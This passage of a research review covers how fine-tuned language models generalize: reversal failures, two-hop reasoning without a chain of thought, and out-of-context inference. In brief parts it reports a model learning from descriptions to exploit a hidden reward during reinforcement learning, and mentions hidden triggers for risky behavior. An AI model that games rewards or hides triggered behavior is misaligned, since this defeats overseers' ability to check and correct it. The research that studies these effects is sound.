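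Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested two objectives of this kind. In masked language modeling, the model predicts missing words from the words on both sides. The other objective works with an ordinary left-to-right model. Each training example is a sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the complete sentence, and the model trains only on the complete one. With both objectives, many facts appeared in both directions during training, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one direction.

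Ordinary next-token training scored close to zero on the reversed questions. The other two objectives did better:

| Dataset | Masked language modeling | Left-to-right with blanked copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple symbols, trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% |

The columns do not show which objective is better, because the pretrained models differed. On the last two datasets, masked language modeling used BERT-Large (340 million parameters) and the other method used Gemma-3 (4 billion).

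Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training without ever blanking out the item that a reversed question asks for, such as the celebrity's name. Accuracy on all three datasets fell to 0%. This makes the method's earlier success look less like reasoning, because the training had included nearly the same prediction as the test. When a training example blanks out "Daphne Barrington" and leaves the film in place, the model is trained to predict the director from the film, even though the sentence keeps its original order.

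Jeon and colleagues point out that the prediction is not quite the same, because the missing name comes before the film in training and after it in the reversed question. They studied masked diffusion models, which write text by starting from blanks and filling them in over several rounds. In their one-layer version, a token's position affects how much attention the token gets, but not what it contributes once the model attends to it. Training with the blank at the front therefore raises Y[A, B], and the model can use the same entry when the blank is at the end.

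They tested this by changing only how a one-layer model represents position. On sequences of ten tokens, all versions scored above 98% in the trained order. Reversed accuracy was 11.5% with learned position vectors, which change what each token contributes. It was 43.1% with RoPE, the usual method in current language models, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adds a distance penalty to the attention scores. A left-to-right model of similar size scored 0%.

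Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned larger models with LoRA. On T-REx, a collection of facts about named entities, the results were:

| Model | Type | Trained order | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-8B | Masked diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream-7B | Masked diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Left to right | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Left to right | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Left to right | 100.0% | 0.0% |

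Dream reverses fewer facts than LLaDA, possibly because its developers started from a left-to-right model. On pairs of parents and children, the two diffusion models reversed 44% to 54% of the facts, and the other models reversed at most 16%. These are different base models, and some of the facts may have been in their pretraining data, so the size of the diffusion models' advantage is uncertain. The one-layer experiments used synthetic facts, so they are better evidence that the training method matters.

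### Two entries for one fact

A person who learns who directed a film presumably stores one fact and can recall it given either the film or the director. Coda-Forno and colleagues asked whether a model that passes the reversal test does something similar. They recorded the model's internal activity at the point where it has to supply the answer, and compared the activity for a fact with the activity for its reverse and for other facts. The activity for the reverse was far from the activity for the original under both training objectives.

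Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested whether the model's activity differs in a consistent way between a fact and its reverse. They subtracted the activity for each reverse from the activity for the original, did the same with pairs of different facts, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two kinds of difference. When the model had been trained with blanked copies, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. When the model had been trained with masked language modeling, the classifier mostly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same subject. The researchers conclude that the model stores the two directions separately.

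The measurements alone are fairly weak evidence for this. The answer to the original question is the film and the answer to the reversed one is the director, so the activity just before the answer would differ even if the model used a single stored fact for both. The researchers also acknowledge that a linear classifier would miss a more complicated link. The blanking experiment is more persuasive, because a model that stored a single reversible fact should not need separate practice in each direction. Jeon and colleagues' theory also fits, because Y[B, A] and Y[A, B] are separate numbers in their table and filling in blanks trains both.

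If the conclusion is right, passing a reversal test does not show that the model learned both directions as a single fact. A developer who corrects the fact in one direction may leave it unchanged in the other.

### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept next-token training but added statements to the data that connect a thing to itself, such as "the name of Bob is Bob". These statements contain no information about who is married to whom, yet Ma and colleagues prove that adding them can make a one-layer model reverse the facts it has learned.

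The proof relies on a tendency of gradient descent. Many different weight tables fit the training data, and in this model training moves toward one with a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is small when a few simple patterns account for the whole table. A two-by-two table shows the idea. The columns are for seeing A and B, the rows are for predicting A and B, and x is the entry for predicting A from B, which the data never mention:

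- With the forward fact alone, the rows are (0, x) and (1, 0). The norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0.
- With the identity statements added, the rows are (1, x) and (1, 1). The norm is √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|), which is smallest when x = 1.

The simplest way to complete the pattern in the second table is to fill in the reversed fact. The full proof also assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", as if it had already learned in pretraining that the two relations are inverses.

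Ma and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B with 100 invented couples. Simply adding "the name of Alice is Alice" failed, so they used a longer form. For each couple, the training data contained three kinds of question and answer:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (six copies)
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice
- The name of Bob is Bob

In the test, the model had to name Bob's wife. Accuracy was about 50%, up from zero after training on the forward facts alone. With 100 couples, a model that had only learned to answer with some wife's name would be right about 1% of the time, so the tested model must have learned many of the individual pairs.

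This result is more interesting than the success of blanking because here the model never practices predicting Alice from Bob. It does practice producing Alice's name, but only when the question already includes it. Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the model must train on the reversed prediction may therefore hold only for the objectives they tested.

The method is fragile, though. Accuracy was nearly 100% for one-token names, about 50% for ordinary two-token names and about 10% for three-token names. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of copying whatever name follows "the wife of", answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Results depended heavily on weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training. Accuracy was 12% with weight decay at 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. Ma and colleagues used the value that scored best on the reversal test itself, so the 50% is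 probably somewhat too high.

For now, the identity bridge matters more to theory than to practice. A developer who can write "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" can just as easily add the reversed sentence, "Bob's wife is Alice", to the data, which is a more direct remedy.

### Relations that cannot be reversed

Swapping the names in a true statement, as the labels "A is B" and "B is A" suggest, does not always produce another true statement. Under Jeon and colleagues' more careful definition, if training presents A in relation R to B, the test should ask about B in the inverse relation to A. The inverse of "more dangerous than" is "less dangerous than", and the inverse of "parent of" is "child of".

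Reversing a relation can produce a question with more than one correct answer. Bob has two parents, so Jeon and colleagues accept either one. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name a parent's child, it might correctly name the celebrity's brother or sister instead of the celebrity. They therefore asked each question ten times and counted a success if GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once. For the invented celebrities, they avoided the problem by giving each person a unique description.

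Other statements do not support the reversed claim. Every dog is a mammal, but a model that learned to reverse everything would wrongly conclude that every mammal is a dog. Jeon and colleagues say that their theory does not explain when a model will reverse too much. A test of any fix should therefore include statements whose reverse is false, and check that the model's confidence in the false reversals has not risen.

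## Testing deductions that combine several facts

A reversal uses only one fact, but many useful conclusions require combining two. For example, if a new law covers all lenders and a certain firm is a lender, the law covers that firm. A model that gives this answer may have combined the two facts, or it may only have learned that certain words tend to occur together. A test can distinguish these possibilities only if it includes questions on which word association gives the wrong answer.

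### Syllogisms about nonsense words

A syllogism draws a conclusion about two things from what two statements tell about a third. Lampinen and colleagues wrote 69 training examples of this kind, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The test names only yomp and troff, and the model has to judge how they are related. The experimenters compare the likelihoods of six conclusions:

- All, some or no troff are yomp
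- All, some or no yomp are troff

The right answer is that all troff are yomp, and a random guess finds it one time in six.

A model can also reach "All troff are yomp" by word association, without any logic. Fine-tuning makes "glon" likely after "All troff are" and "yomp" likely after "All glon are", so the model can follow the chain from "troff" to "glon" to "yomp".

Now suppose that the first statement is "No glon are yomp". The chain still leads from troff through glon to yomp, so it still suggests that all troff are yomp. In fact, no troff are yomp. ("No yomp are troff" means the same, so the experimenter should accept either.)

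A good test therefore includes both forms, with different nonsense words in each, and gives credit only when the model gets both right. A model that relies on the chain will then score zero. A model could still pass by copying the word "no" from the statements. A third form prevents this by pairing "All glon are yomp" with "All glon are troff". Both statements begin with "all", but they support only the conclusion that some troff are yomp, assuming any glon exist.

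Before learning the examples, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about as well as guessing. Fine-tuning raised its score somewhat, but Lampinen and colleagues suspect the gain came from syllogisms on which association happens to give the right answer. In-context learning did much better, though part of its lead may come from the model copying quantifiers from the statements in its prompt.

### A hierarchy of invented categories

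In most real documents, facts support one another, unlike in isolated syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues therefore built a larger test from real knowledge about animals and objects. It has 110 categories, each with one to six properties of its own plus those it inherits from broader categories. They replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They spread the facts over 2,200 documents of 4 to 20 sentences, most written like short encyclopedia articles.

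The wrong answers also use words that appear in the documents, so familiarity alone does not help. If the right answer is "gruds are rony", a wrong one might be "gruds are zept", where the documents describe some other animal as zept. Each question has four options, so chance accuracy is 25%. A follow-up from the same line of work, *Latent learning* (2025), increases the number of entities to 1,100 and the number of options to 64, which lowers chance accuracy to about 1.6%.

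The original test has four kinds of question:

| Questions | What the model has to do | In-context learning compared with fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrasings | Recognize a trained fact in new words | Somewhat better |
| Reversals | Go from "gruds are abmes" to "abmes include gruds" | Much better, though fine-tuning beats chance |
| Syllogisms | Combine "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony" | Much better |
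| Held-out categories | Infer a category's properties from its parent category alone | Barely better, and both do poorly |

Lampinen and colleagues think the fine-tuned model did better on these reversals than on the fictional celebrities, where it scored near zero, because related facts gave it another way to reach the answer. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings and that wings go with birds. It can then prefer "eagles are a type of bird" without having reversed the training statement. A developer who fine-tunes on documents with many related facts may benefit from this, but cannot count on it for an isolated fact.

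The same kind of cue can help with the syllogisms. If the documents mention other mammal-like properties of gruds, the model may guess that gruds are warm-blooded without using the fact that they are mammals. The held-out categories lack most such cues because the training data give only the parent category of each. They are therefore the cleanest test of deduction in the set, and having the documents in the prompt helped least on them.

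This may have a less interesting explanation. For their largest datasets, the experimenters put only a random eighth of the documents (275 of 2,200) in the prompt, because the model did worse with longer prompts. If the only fact about a held-out category was in a document they left out, the model could not have recovered it by reasoning. The test is worth repeating with the necessary documents always in the prompt.

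The advantage of in-context learning also depends on the model. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, in-context learning did worse than fine-tuning on some kinds of questions, including the syllogisms.

### An invented procedure

All these tests concern facts. To test a skill, Lampinen and colleagues invented "derivatoids", which transform a mathematical expression by rules that resemble those for derivatives but give different results. Three of the rules are:

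- An exponential bˣ becomes xᵇ
- A logarithm log_b(x) becomes log_b(log_b(x))
- A product u × v becomes v × u + du × dv, where du and dv are the derivatoids of u and v

For log₃₉(x) × 64ˣ, the derivatoid of the first factor is log₃₉(log₃₉(x)) and that of the second is x⁶⁴, so the answer is 64ˣ × log₃₉(x) + log₃₉(log₃₉(x)) × x⁶⁴. The rules are never stated, and the model has to infer them from solved examples. The test combines familiar types of function in ways the examples did not, such as multiplying an exponential by a logarithm when the examples paired each with something else.

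In-context learning did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples. Its score hardly changed as the experimenters added more, while fine-tuning's rose steadily. Surprisingly, both methods did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones.

This result is preliminary, and the scoring may hide differences. The experimenters used ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit for text shared with the correct answer. The correct answer to any product contains both original factors, so a model can get credit by copying the question. Exact-match scoring would show more clearly how often the model applied every rule correctly.

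Fine-tuning the model on eight examples in which each answer began with a note such as "this looks like an exponential function multiplied by a trigonometric function" improved its score. Placing the same notes after the answers did not, so the benefit probably came from writing the note before answering. For deductions from trained facts, writing before answering can make a much larger difference.

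### Two facts learned separately

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested models on two-hop questions about invented people. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The question is where Russ's spouse was born. Hay is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but is not named in the question.

The experiment used 693 such chains. Its training data stated both facts of each chain, in separate documents and 30 wordings. For 450 chains, the data also included the two-hop question, answered both with a written chain of thought and immediately, so that the model could learn how to combine facts. The test used the two-hop questions for the other 243 chains.

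Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all recalled the single facts well. They also answered most of the new two-hop questions correctly when they could reason in writing, but all four did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The researchers checked whether the models had learned something that accuracy did not reveal. For the two open models, they compared the loss on the correct cities with the loss after shuffling the cities among the questions. The two losses were nearly the same throughout training, so the correct city had not become noticeably more probable than another character's.

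Accuracy without a chain of thought stayed at chance even when Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into higher ones. They forced this order because a language model processes text through a fixed series of layers, so it has to retrieve Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If the order of the layers had been the only problem and facts were spread evenly, the model should already have answered about half of the questions correctly. Rewarding the model for internally representing the bridge entity did not help with new questions either.

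### What a pass with written reasoning shows

A fine-tuned model that passes only with a chain of thought has learned both facts, can retrieve each one from the right cue, and can combine them once they are in its context. Fine-tuning has not given it the ability to combine them without writing them out first.

A model that writes several paragraphs of reasoning about a customer's contract may successfully combine facts it learned from separate documents, but the same model could fail to combine them as a classifier that has to output one label, or in a test that scores its likelihoods. Experimenters should therefore allow a chain of thought for both in-context learning and fine-tuning, or for neither. If only the fine-tuned model reasons in writing, the comparison no longer shows how well it uses the facts stored in its weights.

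Written reasoning works better here than for reversals because the question supplies the starting point. The model can write that Russ is married to Hay and then state where Hay was born, because it learned both facts in that direction.

A model's ability to reason about new facts in a chain of thought may also depend on the fine-tuning data. When Balesni and colleagues left example chains of thought out of training, Llama's accuracy with a chain of thought fell considerably, though it could still recall the individual facts. So a low score after training on plain statements can mean that the model has not learned to recall these facts step by step.

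Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about what it has learned. To test whether this teaches a general skill or only the structure of one dataset, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) adapts the hierarchy of invented categories and adds a second one for testing, with the same depth and branching but different names and some different inherited properties. A model therefore cannot do well on the second hierarchy by remembering the first.

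### Two facts in one document or one prompt

Balesni and colleagues next put both facts of each chain in the same training document. Llama could then answer some new two-hop questions without a chain of thought. It could also do so without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts and the facts about ten other couples, all in random order.

The prompt result is better evidence of deduction than the shared-document result. In the shared documents, the text about Russ later mentions Showing, so training can link the two directly and the model may answer without using Hay. The same kind of association can solve the easy syllogism. The link should weaken when other cities appear nearby, and accuracy fell when the researchers added facts about three other couples to each document. With ten other couples, accuracy was back to chance, although the correct answers still had a lower loss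 than shuffled ones.

Small models can fail at two-hop deductions even when the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch and tested them before any instruction training. The prompt gave three people's birth years and stated that each person in a second group of three was born in the same year as someone in the first. The model had to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing scores 33.3%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and all the other models stayed within five points of chance. Adding about 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the larger models' advantage.

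The same models scored at least 99% when the prompt stated the requested year directly and contained no unrelated text, so they could read the facts. To make a deduction from several facts in the prompt, a model must also be able to combine them.

### One new fact and one old one

Developers often want a model to connect new information with what it already knows. Balesni and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on invented facts that linked people to real things, such as a fictional woman whose favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked the model who created her favorite language or when it was released, without naming Scala.

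Across 17 such datasets, Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. Without a chain of thought, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, roughly a third of the 64% or so that a model would have scored if it could always combine the facts it knew. Its success varied widely with the kind of fact.

Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one old fact made such a difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small transformer from scratch on symbolic facts and gave it practice at combining only some of them. It could later combine a new pair of facts if it had practiced using the second fact as a second step, even if it had never combined the first with anything. If it had never used the second fact that way, it failed however long the training lasted.

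They attribute this to the different roles of the model's layers. When the model answers a single-fact question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn it into output. A two-hop question needs the upper layers to look up the second fact, and single-fact training never trains them to do that.

The example of Scala's creator fits this account well, because the pretraining data probably contain many sentences that refer to Scala indirectly and then use a fact about it. Hay's birthplace appeared only in training on single facts, so the model was never trained to use it as the second step of a deduction.

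Experiments with more natural text point the same way. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered up to 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of two-hop ones. The researchers then added combined facts to the pretraining data for some of the people:

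| Text added in pretraining | Two-hop accuracy, people in the added text | Two-hop accuracy, other people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined facts that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Combined facts that leave the friend's name out | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, in sentences and as structured data | 76% | 1% |

The first column of results comes from people whose two-hop questions the researchers kept out of fine-tuning. However, the added text probably stated many of the answers, as in a sentence that gives the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend. The 76% may therefore mostly reflect recall of those answers. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people, not a general way of combining facts. A developer who adds combined facts about some customers is therefore unlikely to improve the model's answers about others.

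Changing the architecture may do more. Zhang and colleagues ran their model's intermediate results through the same layers twice, so that the layers that had learned a fact could also use it in the second step. This looped model succeeded on every kind of combination. Zhang and Chen (2026) found in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that looping alone was not enough in a stricter test, where none of the two-hop training examples had included the bridge entity. Two looped models that also passed the bridge entity to the second loop as a token embedding answered almost every question, but only when the training targets were limited to the answers. When such a model was trained on every token, as language models normally are, its accuracy rose and then declined, even though it could still recall both facts.

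### Results for newer models

The models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned date from 2024. More recent tests show that models' general ability to combine facts without a chain of thought has improved quickly. But these tests mostly use facts from pretraining, so they leave open whether a current model could combine two facts it learned in fine-tuning.

Tests of whether a model can combine facts have to exclude questions it could answer from memory. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the bridge (the item linking the two facts) was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. A single average would not show this difference, so a test should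 use several kinds of bridge.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, combined facts in unusual ways so that models were unlikely to have memorized the answers. One question asks for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-hop questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 34% and Opus 4 scored 7%.

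The scores for Gemini and Opus come from prompts that also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. These add no information, but they give the model more tokens to process before it answers. Without them, Gemini's two-hop score was 46%. Gemini's results are less certain than the others because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and rejected any answer that came with visible reasoning, but some of the remaining answers may have used hidden reasoning.

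He also gave Claude Opus 4.5 all the necessary facts in the prompt, as lookup tables. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. So the difficulty Allen-Zhu found with facts in the prompt seems to be a limitation of small base models.

In informal tests in September 2026, Subramani estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could combine facts from pretraining across four or five hops without a chain of thought, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. One question asked for the element whose atomic number is the number of letters in the surname of the inventor after whom Belgrade's airport is named. Astra always answered correctly, and Sol did so 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the national capital farthest down the Danube, Astra scored 70% and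 Sol 0%. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's score fell to 20%.

Subramani tested only 24 questions, which he wrote himself, and ran each at least 20 times. The API reported no reasoning tokens. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), which used a broader set of tasks, also found much better performance on work that requires several steps in sequence, including multi-hop lookups.

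Subramani assumes that Astra has a looped architecture, though Raschka, writing the same month, treated this as rumor. Subramani suspects that looping helps a lot with this kind of reasoning, perhaps because the model gets several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. The small looped models make that plausible. Better pretraining could also explain some of the improvement, since a larger and more varied body of text gives a model more practice at using each fact as a second step.

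## Inferences that fine-tuning draws from scattered documents

Despite its failures on reversals and two-hop questions, fine-tuning can do more than store sentences. In several experiments, models trained on many separate documents and then did something that no document had demonstrated, often without a chain of thought and with none of the documents in the prompt. In one case, fine-tuning also did better than in-context learning.

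### Acting on a description

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots for *Taken out of context*. One, Pangolin, replied in German. Another, Aardvark, replied with a country's international calling code, and a third, Raccoon, gave the opposite of an adjective. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, but never on examples of these tasks. The test prompt gave a chatbot's name and a question, and the model had to answer as that chatbot would.

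After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading. With 300 paraphrases of each description, it scored 17%. That is still low, since a model that performed one of the seven tasks perfectly and the others never would score 14%. Even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot was supposed to do, but they had more trouble doing it.

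An inference that rarely shows in a model's answers can still affect later training. Berglund and colleagues took a LLaMA model that had learned the descriptions and trained it by reinforcement learning to write film reviews. The reward was up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German, although the prompt did not mention German. After 500 gradient steps, the model wrote in German 88% of the time. A control model trained on the same documents, except those about Pangolin, never found the larger reward.

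Models can also infer which documents to trust. In another experiment, two fictitious news sources gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots, and for 40 of them the training data also showed which source was right. When one source was right in three out of four of those cases, GPT-3 gave that source's description 92% of the time when asked about the other 20 chatbots. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such results as the model inferring a source's reliability from the training data and then using it to judge the source's other statements.

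### Descriptions that conflict with examples

Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, gave the model examples that pointed one way and descriptions that pointed the other. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which an assistant gave advice about broken objects but refused to give any about body parts. Some models also trained on statements that the assistant should answer questions about particular body parts, which the conversations never mentioned. Advice always began with "Sure" and refusals with "Sorry", so the effect of a description is

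effect = log [p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] with descriptions − log [p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] without them

with the sign reversed when the description calls for a refusal. The average effect was 0.58 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. Meinke and Evans equate this to raising the chance of advice from 1% to 3%, but that seems too generous. An increase of 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which turns 1% into 1.8%.

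Their second task tested whether the model was only matching words. The examples were profiles of teachers, 80% male in European countries and 80% female in African ones, or the other way round. The descriptions said that nearly all teachers in some country missing from the examples were of one gender. The researchers then made word matching harder in several ways:

| Version of the test | GPT-3 175B | Llama-2 7B |
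| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.52 nats | 1.46 nats |
| Prompt names the capital instead of the country | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Descriptions name only cities in the country | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Descriptions use "men" and "women", not "male" and "female" | 0.35 | 1.06 |

The effect shrank but did not disappear, so the models had learned more than which words occur together. But it was still modest. Where the examples imply a 20% chance that a teacher is female and the descriptions imply roughly 90%, an effect of 0.52 nats raises the 20% to about 30%, and one of 1.46 nats raises it to about 52%. Within the GPT-3 family, size made surprisingly little difference, with an effect of 0.31 nats in the smallest model (0.4 billion parameters) and 0.52 in the largest.

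### Naming a hidden city

In those studies, the training documents stated the fact that the model had to use. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, left the fact out and trained only on evidence for it. They call the ability to infer the missing fact "inductive out-of-context reasoning". In their clearest example, the model has to work out which real city a code name such as "City 50337" stands for.

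One training document might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometers, which places the city on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from Santiago, 11,800 kilometers, narrows the location to at most two points where the circles cross. If the distances were exact, a third would normally identify the location. But the researchers added a random error of up to 200 kilometers and rounded to the nearest hundred, so a model has to combine more documents to locate the city precisely. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away, because a very short distance would give away the answer.

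The five hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The training data consisted of questions about the distance and compass direction between each hidden city and 500 known cities, with every question phrased in five ways. Including a few comparisons among the hidden cities, there were 5,045 documents per city and 25,225 in total. GPT-3.5 trained on each document once.

The fine-tuned model named the city correctly 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred to answer questions about the city's food, which no training document mentioned. When it had to pick a common food in City 50337 from five options, with the four wrong ones taken from nearby countries, it gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

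The researchers included a standard instruction in every document explaining that the codes stood for real cities, so the model only had to work out which ones. The cities were also famous, which helped. When the researchers tried Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even when they included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The 56% result is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would identify an obscure place.

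### The same evidence in the prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also put the documents in GPT-3.5's prompt. They tried 10, 100 and 200 documents about the city in question, choosing those that compared it with the most populous known cities, and reported the best result. The prompted model did no better than its baseline on any question about the hidden cities. GPT-4o did better with documents in its prompt, but still worse than fine-tuning.

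This is a real advantage for fine-tuning, but the two models didn't have the same amount of data. The fine-tuned model had 5,045 documents per city, and the prompted model had at most 200. Having fewer documents probably doesn't explain the prompted model's failure, because a few distances nearly determine a city's location, and going from 10 documents to 200 helped little or not at all.

The ban on written reasoning probably matters more, because locating a city from distances takes many steps of calculation, and the prompted model had to do them all before its first word. Fine-tuning spread the work over nearly 800 gradient steps. Treutlein and colleagues left in-context learning with a chain of thought to future work, and they chose their tasks to show what fine-tuning could do. A current model that can reason in writing might well find the city from a handful of distances, so this result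 is not a good basis for choosing between fine-tuning and prompting today.

Fine-tuning also did better on their other four tasks, though its absolute accuracy was sometimes poor:

- **Functions.** The model saw single inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed functions, such as x + 14. It could write down most of the simple ones, but it struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition.
- **Mixtures.** Each training document used one of two functions without naming it. The model identified the pair more often than the baseline, but not often.
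- **Coins.** The model saw one coin flip per document. Models preferred to say that a biased coin came up 80% of the time on its favored side, even when the true figure was 70%, but those trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly.
- **Parity.** The model saw whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even. It gave the correct hidden values an average probability of 80%.

In-context learning beat its baselines on functions and mixtures, and essentially failed on coins and parity.

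### A replication and a simple mechanism

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B. When they applied LoRA to every layer, the model learned to predict distances and outputs but could almost never say what the city or function was. It often could when they applied LoRA to only one well-chosen layer. The researchers think the smaller adapter overfits less. A failure to find the inference with one LoRA setup therefore doesn't show that the model is incapable of it.

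The single-layer version also made the change easier to examine. Wang and colleagues found that what LoRA added to the model's internal activity on different tokens nearly always lay along the same direction. LoRA had in effect learned a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes the model toward some concept. When they trained such a vector directly and added it wherever the code name appeared, the model did at least as well as with LoRA.

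On this account, the model already has a concept of Tokyo, connected to everything it knows about Japan. Training only has to make the code name activate that concept, and the model can then answer questions about the country and its food. The same mechanism appeared in a model that had learned to choose the safe option in every example. Its vector was closest to words such as "cautious" and to words for "reduce" in several languages. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce one earlier finding, that a model can report a hidden trigger for its own risky behavior, because both LoRA and steering vectors did poorly on that task.

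Training on narrow examples can also shift a model's outlook well beyond the subject of those examples. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat found this effect by training on politically slanted answers to 200 dry economics questions.

### Learning to run a program from its code

In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on a procedure's instructions could carry it out on new inputs, which requires more than identifying a single hidden city. One of their invented Python functions, Blaankle, doubles a number and takes the absolute value, so Blaankle of −3 is 6. They gave the model the function's name and an input in a word problem and checked its output, so reciting the code was not enough.

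Training on the code alone did not teach the models to run it. The method that worked best had two stages:

1. The model trains on the code of 100 functions together with 30 worked examples of each.
2. It trains on the code of 100 new functions, with no examples.

Qwen3-14B then computed the new functions correctly 37% of the time on average, up from zero. Either stage alone produced little or no improvement. The first stage teaches the model how code relates to behavior, which it can then apply to later code. Varied prompts around the code were also essential.

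The claim in the paper's subtitle, that an instruction is worth 100 examples, refers to a comparison between two versions of the second stage. In one, the model trains on a function's source code. In the other, it trains on up to 100 examples of the function being run, with either the steps written out or only inputs and outputs, depending on how the test lets the model answer. After training on the code, Qwen3-14B ran the function about as well as it did after training on the 100 examples, or better.

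Both versions start from a model that has completed the first stage, so the figure leaves out the 3,000 worked examples used there. If a developer could teach a function equally well with 100 examples and no first stage, including the first stage would reduce the total number of examples only after about 30 functions. The two versions also differ in the information they provide, because source code defines a function completely, while 100 inputs and outputs are only evidence about it. The figure doesn't compare fine-tuning with prompting either. Models ran the functions more reliably when the code was in the prompt.

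Training on code can correct for unbalanced examples. Cook and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on invented ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. After training on examples that favored certain shifts, the model did worse on the others. Its accuracy varied less between shifts after training on code for the ciphers. A mixture of code and unbalanced examples gave the best results.

The models did better when they could write out the steps, but they could sometimes give the right output immediately. When a test combined two functions learned separately, only GPT-4o had any success without writing out the steps. Plain-English instructions worked less well than code, though the gap was smaller in larger models. Models also wrote valid sentences in invented grammars after training only on the rules.

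Practice at using stored knowledge seems to transfer in other settings too. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, models trained to reason about one hierarchy of invented categories did about as well on a second hierarchy. They had learned the second hierarchy's facts but had never practiced reasoning about them.

### Why these inferences succeed where reversals fail

The loss probably explains much of the difference. Once a model treats City 50337 as Paris, it predicts thousands of other training documents better, so gradient descent reinforces the inference during training. Neither reversing a fact nor working out where Russ's spouse was born helps a model predict the facts it trains on. Evans (2026) similarly suggests in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* that some of the reasoning in cases like the hidden city happens during training, as the model finds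 a way to compress the data.

Redundancy helps because many documents point to the same hidden fact, but it isn't enough. Models still failed to reverse facts when trained on more documents or varied wordings. The extra documents have to make the missing inference useful for prediction, or at least present the fact in varied ways that the model can connect to what it already knows.

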